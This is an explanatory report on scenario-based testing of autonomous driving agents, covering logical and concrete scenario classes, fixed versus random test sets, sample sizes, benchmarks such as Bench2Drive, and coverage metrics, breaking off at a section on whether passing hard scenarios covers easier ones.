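# Testing driving agents by scenario class: coverage, sample size, and fixed versus random test sets

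## What a scenario test of a driving agent consists of

In a scenario test, engineers put a driving agent through a series of staged traffic events, mostly in simulation, and count how often the car crashes. The agent is the program that decides how the car moves, whether people wrote its rules by hand or it learned them by trial and error. Wang, Zhang and Zhao (2021), in *Benchmarking Lane-changing Decision-making for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared four such agents on lane changes. In random traffic, one agent had the best safety rate (the share of runs without a collision), at 97.6%. On a fixed list of scenarios, the same agent came third, with 90.5%.

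### Why road miles are not enough

The worst crashes are so rare that driving a car a long way on real roads may not show whether it is safe. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts the American rate at about one death per 100 million miles.

If p is the chance of a fatal crash in one mile, a car has a chance of (1 − p)^n of covering n miles without one. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than p, a tester must drive about 3/p miles without a death, the distance at which that chance falls to 5%. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that RAND's researchers used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gave 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and a single death would increase the distance required.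 Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, the RAND report behind these calculations, concludes that test-driving alone cannot supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven nearly that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence, but it arrived after the cars were in service, and Waymo calls it "retrospective validation". Before releasing a new software version, the company decides whether it is safe enough using a safety case, a structured argument whose evidence includes test results. A developer cannot wait for another 275 million miles to judge a new version, and the miles driven by earlier versions are only partly applicable to it. The usual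 statistics assume a constant failure rate, and Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that software updates and changing surroundings can break that assumption.

Road results also depend on where the cars drove and what the analyst compares them with. *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymo's crash rate to be 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco. In Waymo's own comparison of injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three cities, 90%. Waymo's cars had similar injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. The human rates were 6.71 and 1.95, so most of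 the difference between the two cities' reductions comes from the human baselines.

In scenario testing, by contrast, the tester chooses the situations. Zhao and colleagues describe a long drive as a random sequence of scenarios, in which each kind appears as often as it does in real traffic. Most of those scenarios are uneventful, so a tester who stages the difficult ones directly avoids driving the miles in between. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), companies now stage such scenarios in simulation as their default way to validate driver-assistance systems.

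Exposure is how often a kind of scenario occurs in real driving. A staged test does not reflect exposure, because the tester decides how many sudden stops the car will meet. A 5% crash rate in the test therefore cannot be read as a crash rate on the road. Finding many faults does not necessarily make the car much safer either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the bugs were of a kind that caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. A scenario test that found only bugs like those would give engineers plenty to fix but leave the road risk almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is better than the other in all conditions.

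### Scenario, simulator, run and failure

A scene is a snapshot of the road, the vehicles and everything else around the car. A scenario is a sequence of scenes during which the agent must act. Steimle, Menzel and Maurer (2021) build their vocabulary on this distinction in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches*. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and traffic conditions in which the developer means the system to work. It limits which scenarios belong in the test. For example, if the system is meant for dry motorways in daylight, a scenario on a snow-covered village street does not belong.

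The simulator supplies the scenes. A common one in research is CARLA, which is built on the Unreal game engine. Its server computes the physics, produces the sensor images and updates the world, while client programs place and control the vehicles. In each small time step, the simulator passes the current scene to the agent, the agent returns an action, and the simulator uses that action to compute the next scene. Engineers call this a closed loop. In an open loop, such as the replay of a recorded drive, the agent's actions don't affect the scene, so the test cannot produce a crash that the agent's own mistake would have caused. In a closed loop, two agents that start from an identical scene are in different traffic from their first differing action onwards, which matters when comparing them.

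A run is one execution of one scenario with one agent. Machine-learning papers usually call it an "episode". To make random choices, such as where to place the other cars, the program uses pseudo-random numbers, which a formula produces from a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence.

A failure is whatever bad outcome the tester has decided to count. In this report it means a collision unless stated otherwise, but Zhao and colleagues note that assessors also count near-misses, deaths, or human takeovers. For Steimle and colleagues, a scenario becomes a test case only when someone adds a criterion for judging it, so the same scenario can be used once to test for collisions and again to test for harsh braking. The failure rate is the number of failed runs divided by the total number of runs, and the safety rate is one minus the failure rate. Converting one to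 the other is often useful because a small drop in the safety rate can mean a large relative rise in failures. When the lane-changing agent's safety rate fell from 97.6% to 90.5%, its crash rate rose about fourfold, from 2.4% to 9.5% of runs.

### One braking car at three levels of detail

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, noticed that a development project needs scenarios described in incompatible ways. Experts listing hazards want ordinary language, while a simulator requires exact numbers in a file. They proposed three levels of description, which they named functional, logical and concrete.

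A functional scenario describes a driving situation in a sentence or two, using an agreed vocabulary. For example, the agent's car follows another car in the right-hand lane of a straight two-lane motorway, and the car ahead brakes. Anyone on the project can read and debate this description.

A logical scenario turns the words into parameters and gives each parameter a range. "Follows" becomes a gap in metres and "brakes" becomes a deceleration. The author can also add a probability distribution for each range, showing how often the values occur in reality, and conditions that relate the parameters to each other. Since one logical scenario stands for a family of events, "logical class" is a clearer term.

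A concrete scenario has one exact value for every parameter. This is the only level that a simulator can execute. With invented but plausible numbers, the braking car looks like this:

| Parameter | Logical class | Concrete scenario A | Concrete scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of both cars at the start | 60 to 130 km/h | 100 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Gap between them | 10 to 80 m | 30 m | 20 m |
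| Deceleration of the car ahead | 2 to 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Condition: gap at least as long as the distance driven in half a second | required | met | met |

The choice of values can decide the result. Suppose the agent brakes as hard as the car ahead but starts later. During the delay it keeps travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), so each second of delay uses up 27.8 metres of the gap. A collision becomes unavoidable after a delay of 30 / 27.8 = 1.08 seconds in scenario A and 0.72 seconds in scenario B. An agent with a delay of 0.9 seconds therefore passes A and crashes in B, although both scenarios belong to the same logical class and a functional description would not distinguish them.

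Any class with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, so a tester has to choose which ones to run. In this example, steps of 10 km/h, 10 m and 2 m/s² give 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 combinations. The condition removes the 24 with a 10-metre gap at 80 km/h or more, leaving 232. Real classes have many more parameters; Menzel and colleagues mention that describing a truck alone could require its dimensions, weight and engine power.

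Neurohr and colleagues later added a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between the functional and the logical. It is a formal, machine-readable description that focuses on how events relate to each other, above all on what causes what. For the braking car, it would record that the car ahead slows first and the agent's car must respond, without yet giving ranges for speed or gap. Steimle and colleagues left this level out of their 2021 vocabulary because the work on it was unfinished. By 2025, Zhao and colleagues listed all four levels as the common scheme.

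### Three meanings of "deterministic"

A deterministic test set is a fixed list of concrete scenarios, the same for every agent. In a stochastic test set, a program generates the scenarios at random, either by sampling the parameters of a class from probability distributions or by using a traffic generator that scatters cars around the agent and lets them drive. Wang and colleagues used one test set of each kind, so they got two safety rates.

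Engineers also call simulators and agents "deterministic", but they mean something else by it. A test can be deterministic in one of these respects and random in the others.

A test set is fixed only in the sense that its list of scenarios does not change. If scenario B is on the list, every agent faces a 20-metre gap at 100 km/h, but an agent that passes B today may fail it tomorrow.

A repeatable test needs a simulator that produces exactly the same run whenever the scenario, agent and seed are the same. Simulators should do this in principle, but *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that common ones do not always succeed, because the physics, image rendering and timing of parallel processes can all introduce small differences.

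Randomness can also come from the agent itself. The same paper gives an example from outside driving, in which a perfectly repeatable simulation tests software that assigns lifts to passengers. The software is the source of randomness because it searches for good assignments with a genetic algorithm, a method that normally relies on random changes to candidate solutions. Learned driving agents can also act randomly. Many of them compute a probability for each action, perhaps 70% for staying in lane, 20% for moving left and 10% for moving right. An agent that always takes the most likely action stays in lane every time it meets that scene, while one that draws an action according to the probabilities changes lanes in about three runs out of ten.

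The confusion is most harmful when someone mistakes repeatability for precision. Suppose a stochastic test set is run with a deterministic simulator and an agent that always takes its most likely action. With the seed fixed at 7, the test returns the same safety rate every time, but that rate still comes from one random draw of traffic. Seed 8 places the cars differently and may well give a different rate. The uncertainty is the spread in rates between seeds, which repeated runs with one seed don't show.

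### The steps in order

A tester makes the following choices in roughly this order, though Steimle and colleagues warn that the phases of a real test overlap and that teams return to earlier ones.

1. Define the logical classes. The tester works out which kinds of event the operational design domain contains, such as a car ahead that brakes or a stationary car that appears suddenly, and writes each one down with its parameters and ranges.
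2. Check the coverage, meaning the share of a defined set of classes or parameter combinations that the tests exercise. A list made up entirely of moving traffic has a hole where the stationary car should be.
3. Choose the concrete scenarios, either as a fixed list or by random draws.
4. Set the number of scenarios in each class. Ten runs without a crash prove little: an agent that fails a quarter of the time manages ten in a row about once in 18 attempts.
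5. Repeat the runs wherever the simulator or the agent varies, so that one lucky pass does not count as a safe scenario.
6. Combine the results into one figure. If the tester divides all failures by all runs, a class with 200 scenarios weighs twenty times as much as a class with 10, whatever their exposure on the road.
7. Compare the agents, and work out whether the difference between their rates is larger than the luck of the draw and the variation between runs would produce on their own.

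## Grouping scenarios into logical classes

A logical class has to be broad enough to cover many versions of a traffic event and specific enough for a simulator to run each one. Test designers often choose its parameters without giving reasons, and their choices change the failure rate even when the agent stays the same.

### Building a class: the cut-in

In a cut-in, a car from the next lane moves into the space ahead of the agent's car. Defining this as a class starts with the road layout and the actors, which stay the same in every version. The road is a straight motorway with two lanes in the same direction, and the actors are the agent's car in one lane and a second car in the other.

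The author then chooses the parameters, which in this class are the agent's speed, the other car's speed, and the gap between the two cars when the other car enters the agent's lane. Anything without a parameter is fixed by assumption. In this class, the other car keeps a constant speed and changes lanes instantly.

Each parameter needs a range. For example, the agent's speed might run from 80 to 130 km/h, the other car's from 60 to 120 km/h, and the gap from 10 to 60 metres. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) describes a class as a space with one dimension per parameter. The three ranges in this example form a box, and each point in the box is one concrete scenario.

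Constraints exclude some combinations of parameter values. Some of these combinations cannot happen, such as a car braking at 8 m/s² on ice. Others don't create the situation the class is meant to test. For example, a car that cuts in while driving faster than the agent pulls away, so the cut-in class requires the other car to be slower.

Finally, the author can attach a probability distribution if recordings of real traffic supply one. It should cover the parameters jointly, because drivers tend to leave longer gaps at higher speeds, and separate distributions would pair high speeds with short gaps too often. Without a distribution, a tester can step through the ranges at equal intervals.

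The step size determines the number of concrete scenarios and also affects the failure rate. Suppose an agent reacts one second after the other car arrives and then brakes at 5 m/s². If it is closing in at v metres per second, it uses up v metres of the gap before braking and v²/10 metres while braking, so it crashes whenever the gap is shorter than v + v²/10 metres.

| | Steps of 10 km/h and 10 m | Steps of 5 km/h and 5 m |
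|---|---|---|
| Values for the agent's speed | 6 | 11 |
| Values for the other car's speed | 7 | 13 |
| Values for the gap | 6 | 11 |
| All combinations | 252 | 1,573 |
| Combinations in which the other car is slower | 162 | 1,078 |
| Crashes of the example agent | 35 | 187 |
| Failure rate | 21.6% | 17.3% |

Halving the step sizes multiplies the number of scenarios by almost seven. As the steps get finer, this factor approaches eight, and with a fourth parameter it would approach sixteen. The failure rate drops by about four percentage points with the first halving and settles near 13% as the steps shrink further. The coarse grid overestimates the failure rate because a larger share of its points lies on the edges of the ranges, and this agent crashes most often at the 10-metre edge.

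In this class the danger rises steadily as the closing speed grows and the gap shrinks, so even the coarse grid contains the worst case. Neurohr and colleagues point out that scenario testing often assumes this kind of smoothness. But software that recognises objects by machine learning can fail after a tiny change in its input, and such a failure may lie between two grid points, where no test will find it. Choosing values by their real-world probability doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that common scenarios matter most for safety and can drop a rare but fatal combination.

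### Where the classes come from

Many classes come from experts and the rules they write. UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, sets benchmarks for three types of scenario: a cut-in, a cut-out (the car ahead leaves the lane and uncovers another vehicle in front of it), and a leading car that slows down. A short list like this is easy to understand and agree on. But experts cannot guarantee that they have thought of everything, as Neurohr and colleagues note, and they cannot work through every combination by hand.

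A computer can list every class if the situation is simple enough. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (Babikian, Ficsor and colleagues, 2024) enumerates the ways cars can cross a junction. A three-way junction with one lane in each direction allows six manoeuvres, because each of the three approaches leads to two exits. The agent's car and one other car therefore have 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of manoeuvres. The paths overlap in 24 of these pairs, which became the dangerous classes. The list is complete only for single manoeuvres by cars that stay on their paths, so it excludes cases such as a driver swinging wide into the wrong lane.

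A crash typology sorts past accidents by what the vehicles were doing just before impact, so every class in it has proved dangerous at least once. In the CARLA simulator, the Longest6 v2 benchmark uses seven types of what *CLEAR* (2026) describes as "pre-crash" scenarios. However, most recorded crashes involve human drivers, who get tired and distracted. A typology based on these crashes would leave out situations that people handle without thinking but in which software can fail.

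Of these sources, only recordings of ordinary traffic show how often each class occurs. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) describes a way to find scenarios in such data using tags. A program tags each vehicle's actions ("changing lane", "braking") and status ("leading vehicle", "driving slower"), and records a start and end time for each tag. An engineer defines a scenario category as a combination of tags, and the program searches for that combination.

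De Gelder and Op den Camp used highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They found 2,992 cut-ins, 3,069 cut-outs and 20,351 cases of a leading car slowing down. Most cut-ins were harmless. Only 362 of them, or 12%, involved a car that was more than 5% slower than the one behind and less than two seconds ahead of it. The recordings contained no collisions or near-collisions.

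These sources work best together. Experts or an enumeration can supply the list of classes, recordings can supply the ranges and frequencies, and a crash typology can reveal classes missing from the list. Neurohr and colleagues call for either evidence that the list is complete or an argument for each omission. Dividing all of traffic into classes reduces the amount of testing only if there is a sound reason to leave a class out.

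### When the parameters leave out what matters

The cut-in class above assumes an instant lane change at constant speed, which no real driver performs. To find out how much such assumptions matter, de Gelder and Op den Camp simulated each recorded scenario twice. In the first simulation, the other vehicles moved as they had in the recording. For the second, the researchers reduced the scenario to a few parameters and rebuilt it from those alone. If the parameters capture what affects the outcome, both simulations should end the same way.

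They kept the 362 demanding cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases in which the leading car braked harder than 2 m/s². Since nobody had crashed in the recordings, they also shortened the distances. They ran every scenario ten times, with the agent's car starting between 2 and 0.2 seconds behind the other vehicle.

In place of driving agents they used four formulas that are meant to represent a skilled and attentive human driver. Reg157 and the "careful and competent" model wait until the time to collision, at current speeds, falls below a threshold. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and the Fuzzy Safety Model react earlier. In the recorded versions, they had this many collisions:

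| Driver model | Cut-in (3,620 runs) | Cut-out (8,190 runs) | Leading car slows (4,820 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | 266 | 21 | 6 |
| Reg157 | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 23 | 15 |
| Careful and competent | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |

Reg157 comes second on cut-ins and last on the other two classes, so the choice of class can change the models' ranking even before any scenario is simplified. The cut-in figures need some caution because they include runs in which the other car hit the agent's car from the side, and a replayed car cannot react when the space next to it is occupied.

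De Gelder and Op den Camp scored each set of parameters on recall and precision. Recall is the share of failures in the recorded versions that the rebuilt versions reproduce. Precision is the share of failures in the rebuilt versions that also occurred in the recorded ones. The F1 score combines them as 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision). Suppose 100 recorded scenarios end in failure, and the rebuilt versions reproduce 80 of those failures and add 40 new ones. Recall is then 0.80, precision 0.67 and F1 0.73. The researchers computed the score separately for collisions and for two measures of near-misses.

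For cut-ins, the instant lane change made the match considerably worse in nearly every case. It left the driver models less time to react, which created dangerous situations that were not in the recorded versions. Adding the other car's average acceleration as a parameter helped.

Braking scenarios rebuilt from the parameters modelled on the UN regulation (the leading car's initial speed, final speed and average deceleration) missed many failures. This is probably because real drivers brake unevenly, so a mild average can hide a second of very hard braking. A class like this makes an agent look safer than it is, while the simplified cut-in has the opposite effect.

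Every set of parameters reproduced Reg157's braking results perfectly on the two near-miss measures, but this was an easy test. Reg157 had failed 4,819 of the 4,820 recorded runs on both measures, so even a crude copy of a scenario would give the right result.

The best match for braking came from singular value decomposition, which compresses a recorded speed curve into a few numbers. Five numbers did better than three or four. But more parameters make it harder to estimate a reliable probability distribution and to cover the whole space, so de Gelder and Op den Camp accept that a simpler class with a lower score is sometimes preferable. They recommend that the regulation require developers to justify their parameters for the system, scenario type and measure in question. They also suggest continuing to simulate some recorded scenarios alongside the simplified ones.

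### What "concrete" and "logical" leave open

Two laboratories can agree on every parameter value and still run different tests. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, trace part of the problem to the original definitions by Menzel and colleagues, which leave unclear whether a concrete scenario's parameter values describe only the starting conditions or also everything that happens afterwards.

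For a cut-in, the starting conditions might be an agent at 110 km/h and another car at 80 km/h, 30 metres ahead. The full course of events gives the position of both cars at every moment, including any crash. A test list can contain only starting conditions and instructions for the other vehicles, because the full course includes the agent's own driving. The 2025 paper calls the specification before the run an "attribute-level concrete scenario" and the complete sequence a "concrete scenario".

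A scenario specification produces a single sequence of events only when the behaviour of every actor is also fixed. If one laboratory's simulated drivers brake to avoid a crash and another's don't, the same list of scenarios is harder in the second laboratory.

The term "logical" is ambiguous in the same way, since a logical class can produce either specifications or complete sequences. The definition includes conditions that link parameters, but according to Neurohr and colleagues, practitioners have not adopted these conditions, and OpenSCENARIO, the standard file format for scenarios, does not include them. In the cut-in example, dropping the condition that the other car must be slower would add 90 coarse-grid scenarios that the agent cannot fail, which would lower its failure rate from 21.6% to 13.9%.

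Logical classes are also poorly suited to identifying matching scenarios in recorded traffic, because they describe how an event is set up and not what happens in it. To identify such scenarios, the 2025 paper recommends abstract scenarios, which specify how events must relate to each other. The tags that de Gelder and Op den Camp describe have a similar purpose.

### Bench2Drive's 44 types and five skills

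Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark in CARLA, divides its 220 routes into 44 scenario types with five routes each. The routes vary in town and weather. Each is only about 150 metres long and contains a single scenario, so a failure can usually be traced to one kind of event.

This design makes testing quick, but *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that such short routes do not test long-term planning and that agents have seen the test towns during training.

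The benchmark also gathers its types into five skills. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), which tested five driving agents that receive perfect information about their surroundings, groups the types as follows:

| Skill | Types | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 16 | 80 | Leaving a parking space |
| Emergency braking | 12 | 60 | A pedestrian crossing the road |
| Overtaking | 9 | 45 | A construction site blocking the lane |
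| Traffic signs only | 5 | 25 | Turning at a red light |
| Giving way | 2 | 10 | Letting an emergency vehicle pass |

One of the agents, PLUTO, scores 34.21% on traffic signs. If this skill included just the 25 routes that count only towards it, every score would be a multiple of 4%, so the skill must also include routes that count towards other skills.

Merging scenario types into skills hides which types an agent handles badly. Bench2Drive's driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the distance completed with penalties for violations. PLUTO averages 100 when a parked vehicle blocks its lane and 13.4 when a construction site does. Both types belong to the overtaking skill. Across all nine overtaking types, PLUTO averages 64.8 and another agent, Diffusion Planner, averages 60.9, but Diffusion Planner scores 65.9 at the same kind of construction site. Each type's average is rough because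 it comes from only five routes, but an engineer who wants to fix PLUTO would learn far more from the type scores than from the skill score.

A skill score can also mislead when the skill covers few scenario types. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 agents, and eight of them have a success rate of exactly 50% for giving way, which has two scenario types. An agent can get that score by always succeeding in one type and always failing in the other, or by succeeding about half the time in both. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent has a specific fault or is unreliable.

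### Faults to look for

A concrete scenario can belong to several logical classes at once, as Steimle and colleagues allow in their vocabulary. For example, a scenario in which a car cuts in and then brakes fits both the cut-in class and the class for a leading car that slows down. An agent that handles this scenario badly may lose points twice for one weakness. A tester can check each concrete scenario against every class and count those that fit more than one, then either redraw the classes or set a rule that assigns each of these scenarios to a single class.

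A single crash rate can mislead when a class mixes easy and dangerous scenarios. The example agent crashed in 21.6% of the coarse-grid cut-ins overall. It never crashed in the 72 scenarios with a speed difference of 10 or 20 km/h, but it crashed in 35 of the other 90, or 39%. Splitting the class by speed difference would show where the agent needs work. It would also stop the crash rate from depending on how many easy scenarios the test author included.

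The ranges in a class can be so easy that every agent passes. If the gap in the cut-in class ran from 10 to 160 metres, the coarse grid would have 432 scenarios and still only 35 crashes, a failure rate of 8.1%. If the gap started at 60 metres, the agent would never crash, because it needs only 57.3 metres even at the largest speed difference. Nor would any other agent that reacts as fast and brakes as hard. One way to catch this problem is to run a deliberately poor agent through the class. If it passes every scenario, the ranges are too easy.

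Too little variation can have the same effect, because an agent may learn the test instead of the skill. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, built an agent that averaged 92.4 on Bench2Drive, then altered one of CARLA's construction sites. When they moved the site to the opposite lane, the agent still steered as if the site were in its own lane. When they removed the traffic cones behind the warning sign but left the sign, the agent did not react to the obstacle. When they started the car closer to the site, the agent planned a path that would have hit it. A class that varied the obstacle's position, appearance and distance would have exposed all three failures.

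## Measuring what the classes and their scenarios cover

A test can miss a dangerous situation because no class describes it, or because nobody ran the right scenario from the class that does. Ten thousand cut-in scenarios do not test how an agent responds to pedestrians, and one mild scenario from each of 500 classes will expose few faults. Coverage therefore needs two measurements, one for the list of classes and one for the scenarios inside each class.

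A useful coverage figure is a percentage that can reach 100 in practice, a requirement that *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) takes from earlier work on robot testing. Some popular counts, such as kilometres driven, scenarios simulated and faults found, can't show how much remains untested, because the first two have no upper limit and nobody knows the total number of faults.

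### Has every class turned up yet?

In 2019 Hauer and colleagues used the coupon collector's problem to study how many traffic scenarios a team must record before it would be surprising if a class were still missing. In this problem, someone collecting picture cards from cereal packets gets the common cards quickly, then waits a long time for the last rare one. Hauer and colleagues treated each recorded scenario as a packet and each class as a card.

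Let p be the share of scenarios that belong to a certain class. The chance that n independent recordings all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which is slightly less than e^(−pn). If K classes occur at least that often, the chance that one or more of them is missing is at most K × e^(−pn). To be confident at level τ of having seen them all, a team therefore needs

n = ln(K / (1 − τ)) / p

recorded scenarios. Take a frequency of one in 1,000 and a confidence of 95%. For a single class, n is ln(20) / 0.001, or 2,996. For ten classes it is 5,298. Nobody knows how many classes are still unseen, but at most 1,000 classes can each make up a thousandth of traffic, so 9,904 recordings are enough in every case.

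Rarer classes take more driving to observe. De Gelder and colleagues found 237,497 scenarios in the highD motorway recordings, which cover just over 40,000 km. At that rate, a team would need about 500,000 km of recordings to be 95% sure of seeing even one example of a class that accounts for one scenario in a million.

Hauer and colleagues used simulation instead of a formula. They added an imaginary class with frequency p to the known classes, drew scenarios at random until every class had appeared, and repeated this many times. With 15 known classes and p set to one in 10,000, they needed 29,996 scenarios. The formula gives 29,957 for the imaginary class alone, so the known classes must have been common enough to make almost no difference.

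Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to real traffic. They trained a neural network on 9,841 three-second scenarios from highD, and it sorted them into groups by the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. The researchers set the number of groups in advance at 64, 128 or 256, of which the network used 253 in the last case. They then calculated how many scenarios would be needed for 95% confidence:

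| Groups | New class at 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Doubling the groups from 64 to 128 multiplies the first figure by almost eight, because finer sorting creates rare groups that take a long time to collect. A group with only one of the 9,841 scenarios would have a frequency of about one in 10,000, for which the formula gives roughly 29,500. That is close to the figure for 128 groups, so at least one group was probably that small.

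The 9,841 scenarios are thus more than enough for 64 groups but less than a third of what 128 groups require. A team can make its data look complete by sorting it into fewer groups, but this risks putting dissimilar events together. Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable way to choose the number of groups.

Their frequencies also don't measure how often each class occurs in real driving, because they selected roughly equal numbers of scenarios with a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right and no lane change, whereas drivers on a real motorway mostly stay in lane. A more basic problem is that the network assigns every scenario to the nearest existing group, so a new kind of event would not be counted as new. The calculation also assumes independent draws from the whole operational design domain, but scenarios from one traffic jam resemble each other, and no number of recordings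 from German motorways will include a village crossing.

A team can avoid the sorting problem by checking its recordings against a fixed list. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 95 types of conflict from a large American study of human drivers. People label some ten-second video clips, and a vision-language model learns from them and labels many more. A small model then learns to predict those labels from data the car's software has already computed. The team can then find out, with little extra computation, which of the 95 types its fleet has met. The method can't reveal a type missing from the list, and the small model learns the vision-language model's mistakes.

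### What the highD recordings cover

De Gelder and colleagues treated each of 109,986 vehicles in highD as the agent's car and searched its surroundings for ten categories of scenario. The most common was following a car at steady speed, with 102,308 cases, and the rarest was merging into an occupied lane, with 819.

Their first metric measures how well the collection covers the operational design domain. They used 18 tags for details such as a truck nearby or a vehicle alongside in the left lane. With ten categories, that makes 180 combinations of tag and category. If N is the number of scenarios found for a combination and n the number required, then

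tag coverage = sum of min(n, N) over all combinations / (n × number of combinations)

Taking the smaller of n and N prevents a surplus in one combination from offsetting a shortage in another. The counts give 100% coverage when n is 10, but 96.6% when n is 100, because nine combinations fall short of 100.

A tester learns more from the list of combinations with too few scenarios than from the percentage, which makes the gap look small. In eight of the nine combinations, the agent's car is changing lanes or merging while another vehicle is alongside or also changing lanes, so the two drivers may head for the same space. The collection has only 12 lane changes in which a nearby vehicle was moving to the right.

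The other three metrics measure how much of the recorded traffic the ten categories account for. Time-based coverage is the share of moments that fall within at least one scenario, and it came to about 75%. Adding a category for having no car ahead would raise it to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a category called "driving on motorway" would do the same, but it would describe nothing useful. False detections also raise the score.

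Actor-based coverage is the share of nearby vehicles that are a main actor in at least one scenario. It was 100% for vehicles in the same lane and up to 10 metres ahead. It fell substantially when the count included other lanes, and again when it included vehicles behind the agent's car, because only one category allows for a main actor that stays there. The last metric also requires each vehicle to be part of a scenario the whole time it is nearby, which generally lowered the scores a little further.

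### Filling the ranges of one class

Inside a class, the simplest measure is grid coverage. The tester divides each parameter's range into steps and counts the share of grid cells that contain at least one run. With k values for each of d parameters, a full grid has k^d scenarios. Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023), in *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, give the example of 15 values for each of three parameters, which makes 3,375. Each further parameter multiplies the total by 15:

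| Parameters | Full grid | Time at one minute per run | Runs that cover every pair of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 4 hours | 225 |
| 3 | 3,375 | 2.3 days | 225 |
| 4 | 50,625 | 35 days | 225 |
| 5 | 759,375 | 1.4 years | 225 |
| 6 | 11,390,625 | 22 years | 225 |

The growth is worse if a parameter changes during the scenario. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a 2021 literature review, treats classes with such parameters separately because the tester must choose a whole curve of values over time. If a car ahead can brake at one of three strengths in each of ten moments, this one parameter has 59,049 possible curves.

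Many runs in a grid may be near-copies of one another. In one class that Schütt and colleagues explored, the agent turns right at a junction while a truck and a second car hide a pedestrian. They varied the agent's starting position, the pedestrian's waiting time and the second car's speed. The car's speed had almost no effect, so a grid with 15 values for each parameter would have 3,375 runs but only about 225 different tests.

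Schütt and colleagues chose about 400 runs by Bayesian optimisation. After each run, the program updates a statistical estimate of how dangerous each part of the class is, then picks a new scenario whose estimated danger is high or uncertain. This finds the dangerous region in few runs but leaves the rest of the class thinly tested. The researchers list the risk of overlooking unknown critical scenarios as future work.

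A full grid can also miss failures. Suppose an agent fails only in a region of the cut-in class that spans 4 km/h in each car's speed and 4 metres in the gap. With steps of 10 km/h and 10 metres, the chance that a grid point lands in that region is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. Halving the steps raises the chance to 51%, although grid coverage is 100% in both cases. Even finer steps would raise it further, but Neurohr and colleagues note that they can produce many redundant tests.

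Mori, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks*, studied this problem for driving functions that rely on neural networks. Schütt and colleagues cite the paper as showing that a grid can miss scenarios more critical than any it includes.

Pair coverage takes fewer runs than testing every combination, because it only requires that, for any two parameters, every pair of values appears in at least one run. With 15 values per parameter, 225 well-chosen runs are enough for up to six parameters. This works well for faults that depend on two values, such as a wet road and a high speed. It is poorly suited to the cut-in, where a crash depends on both cars' speeds and the gap. If a fault needs one exact combination of three values, a set of 225 runs on three parameters has only a one in 15 chance of including it.

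Boundary testing concentrates on the ends of the ranges. At the most dangerous corner of the cut-in class from the previous section, the agent is closing a 10-metre gap at 70 km/h. Even a car that braked immediately at 8 m/s² would need a gap of almost 24 metres, so every agent crashes there. Every reasonable agent passes at the mildest corner, so neither corner helps to compare agents.

The informative boundary is the one between passing and crashing. For the example agent, which reacts after one second and brakes at 5 m/s², it lies at a gap of 23.5 metres when the closing speed is 40 km/h. A tester can find this boundary by repeatedly halving the range of gaps. The agent passes at 35 metres, crashes at 22.5 and passes at 28.75, and after six runs the tester knows the boundary to within a metre. Concluding that every longer gap is safe assumes that an agent that passes a hard scenario will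 also pass easier ones.

### Does passing a hard scenario cover the easier ones?

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this assumption on eight open driving agents. They call one scenario harder than another if every safe way of handling the first would also be safe in the second.

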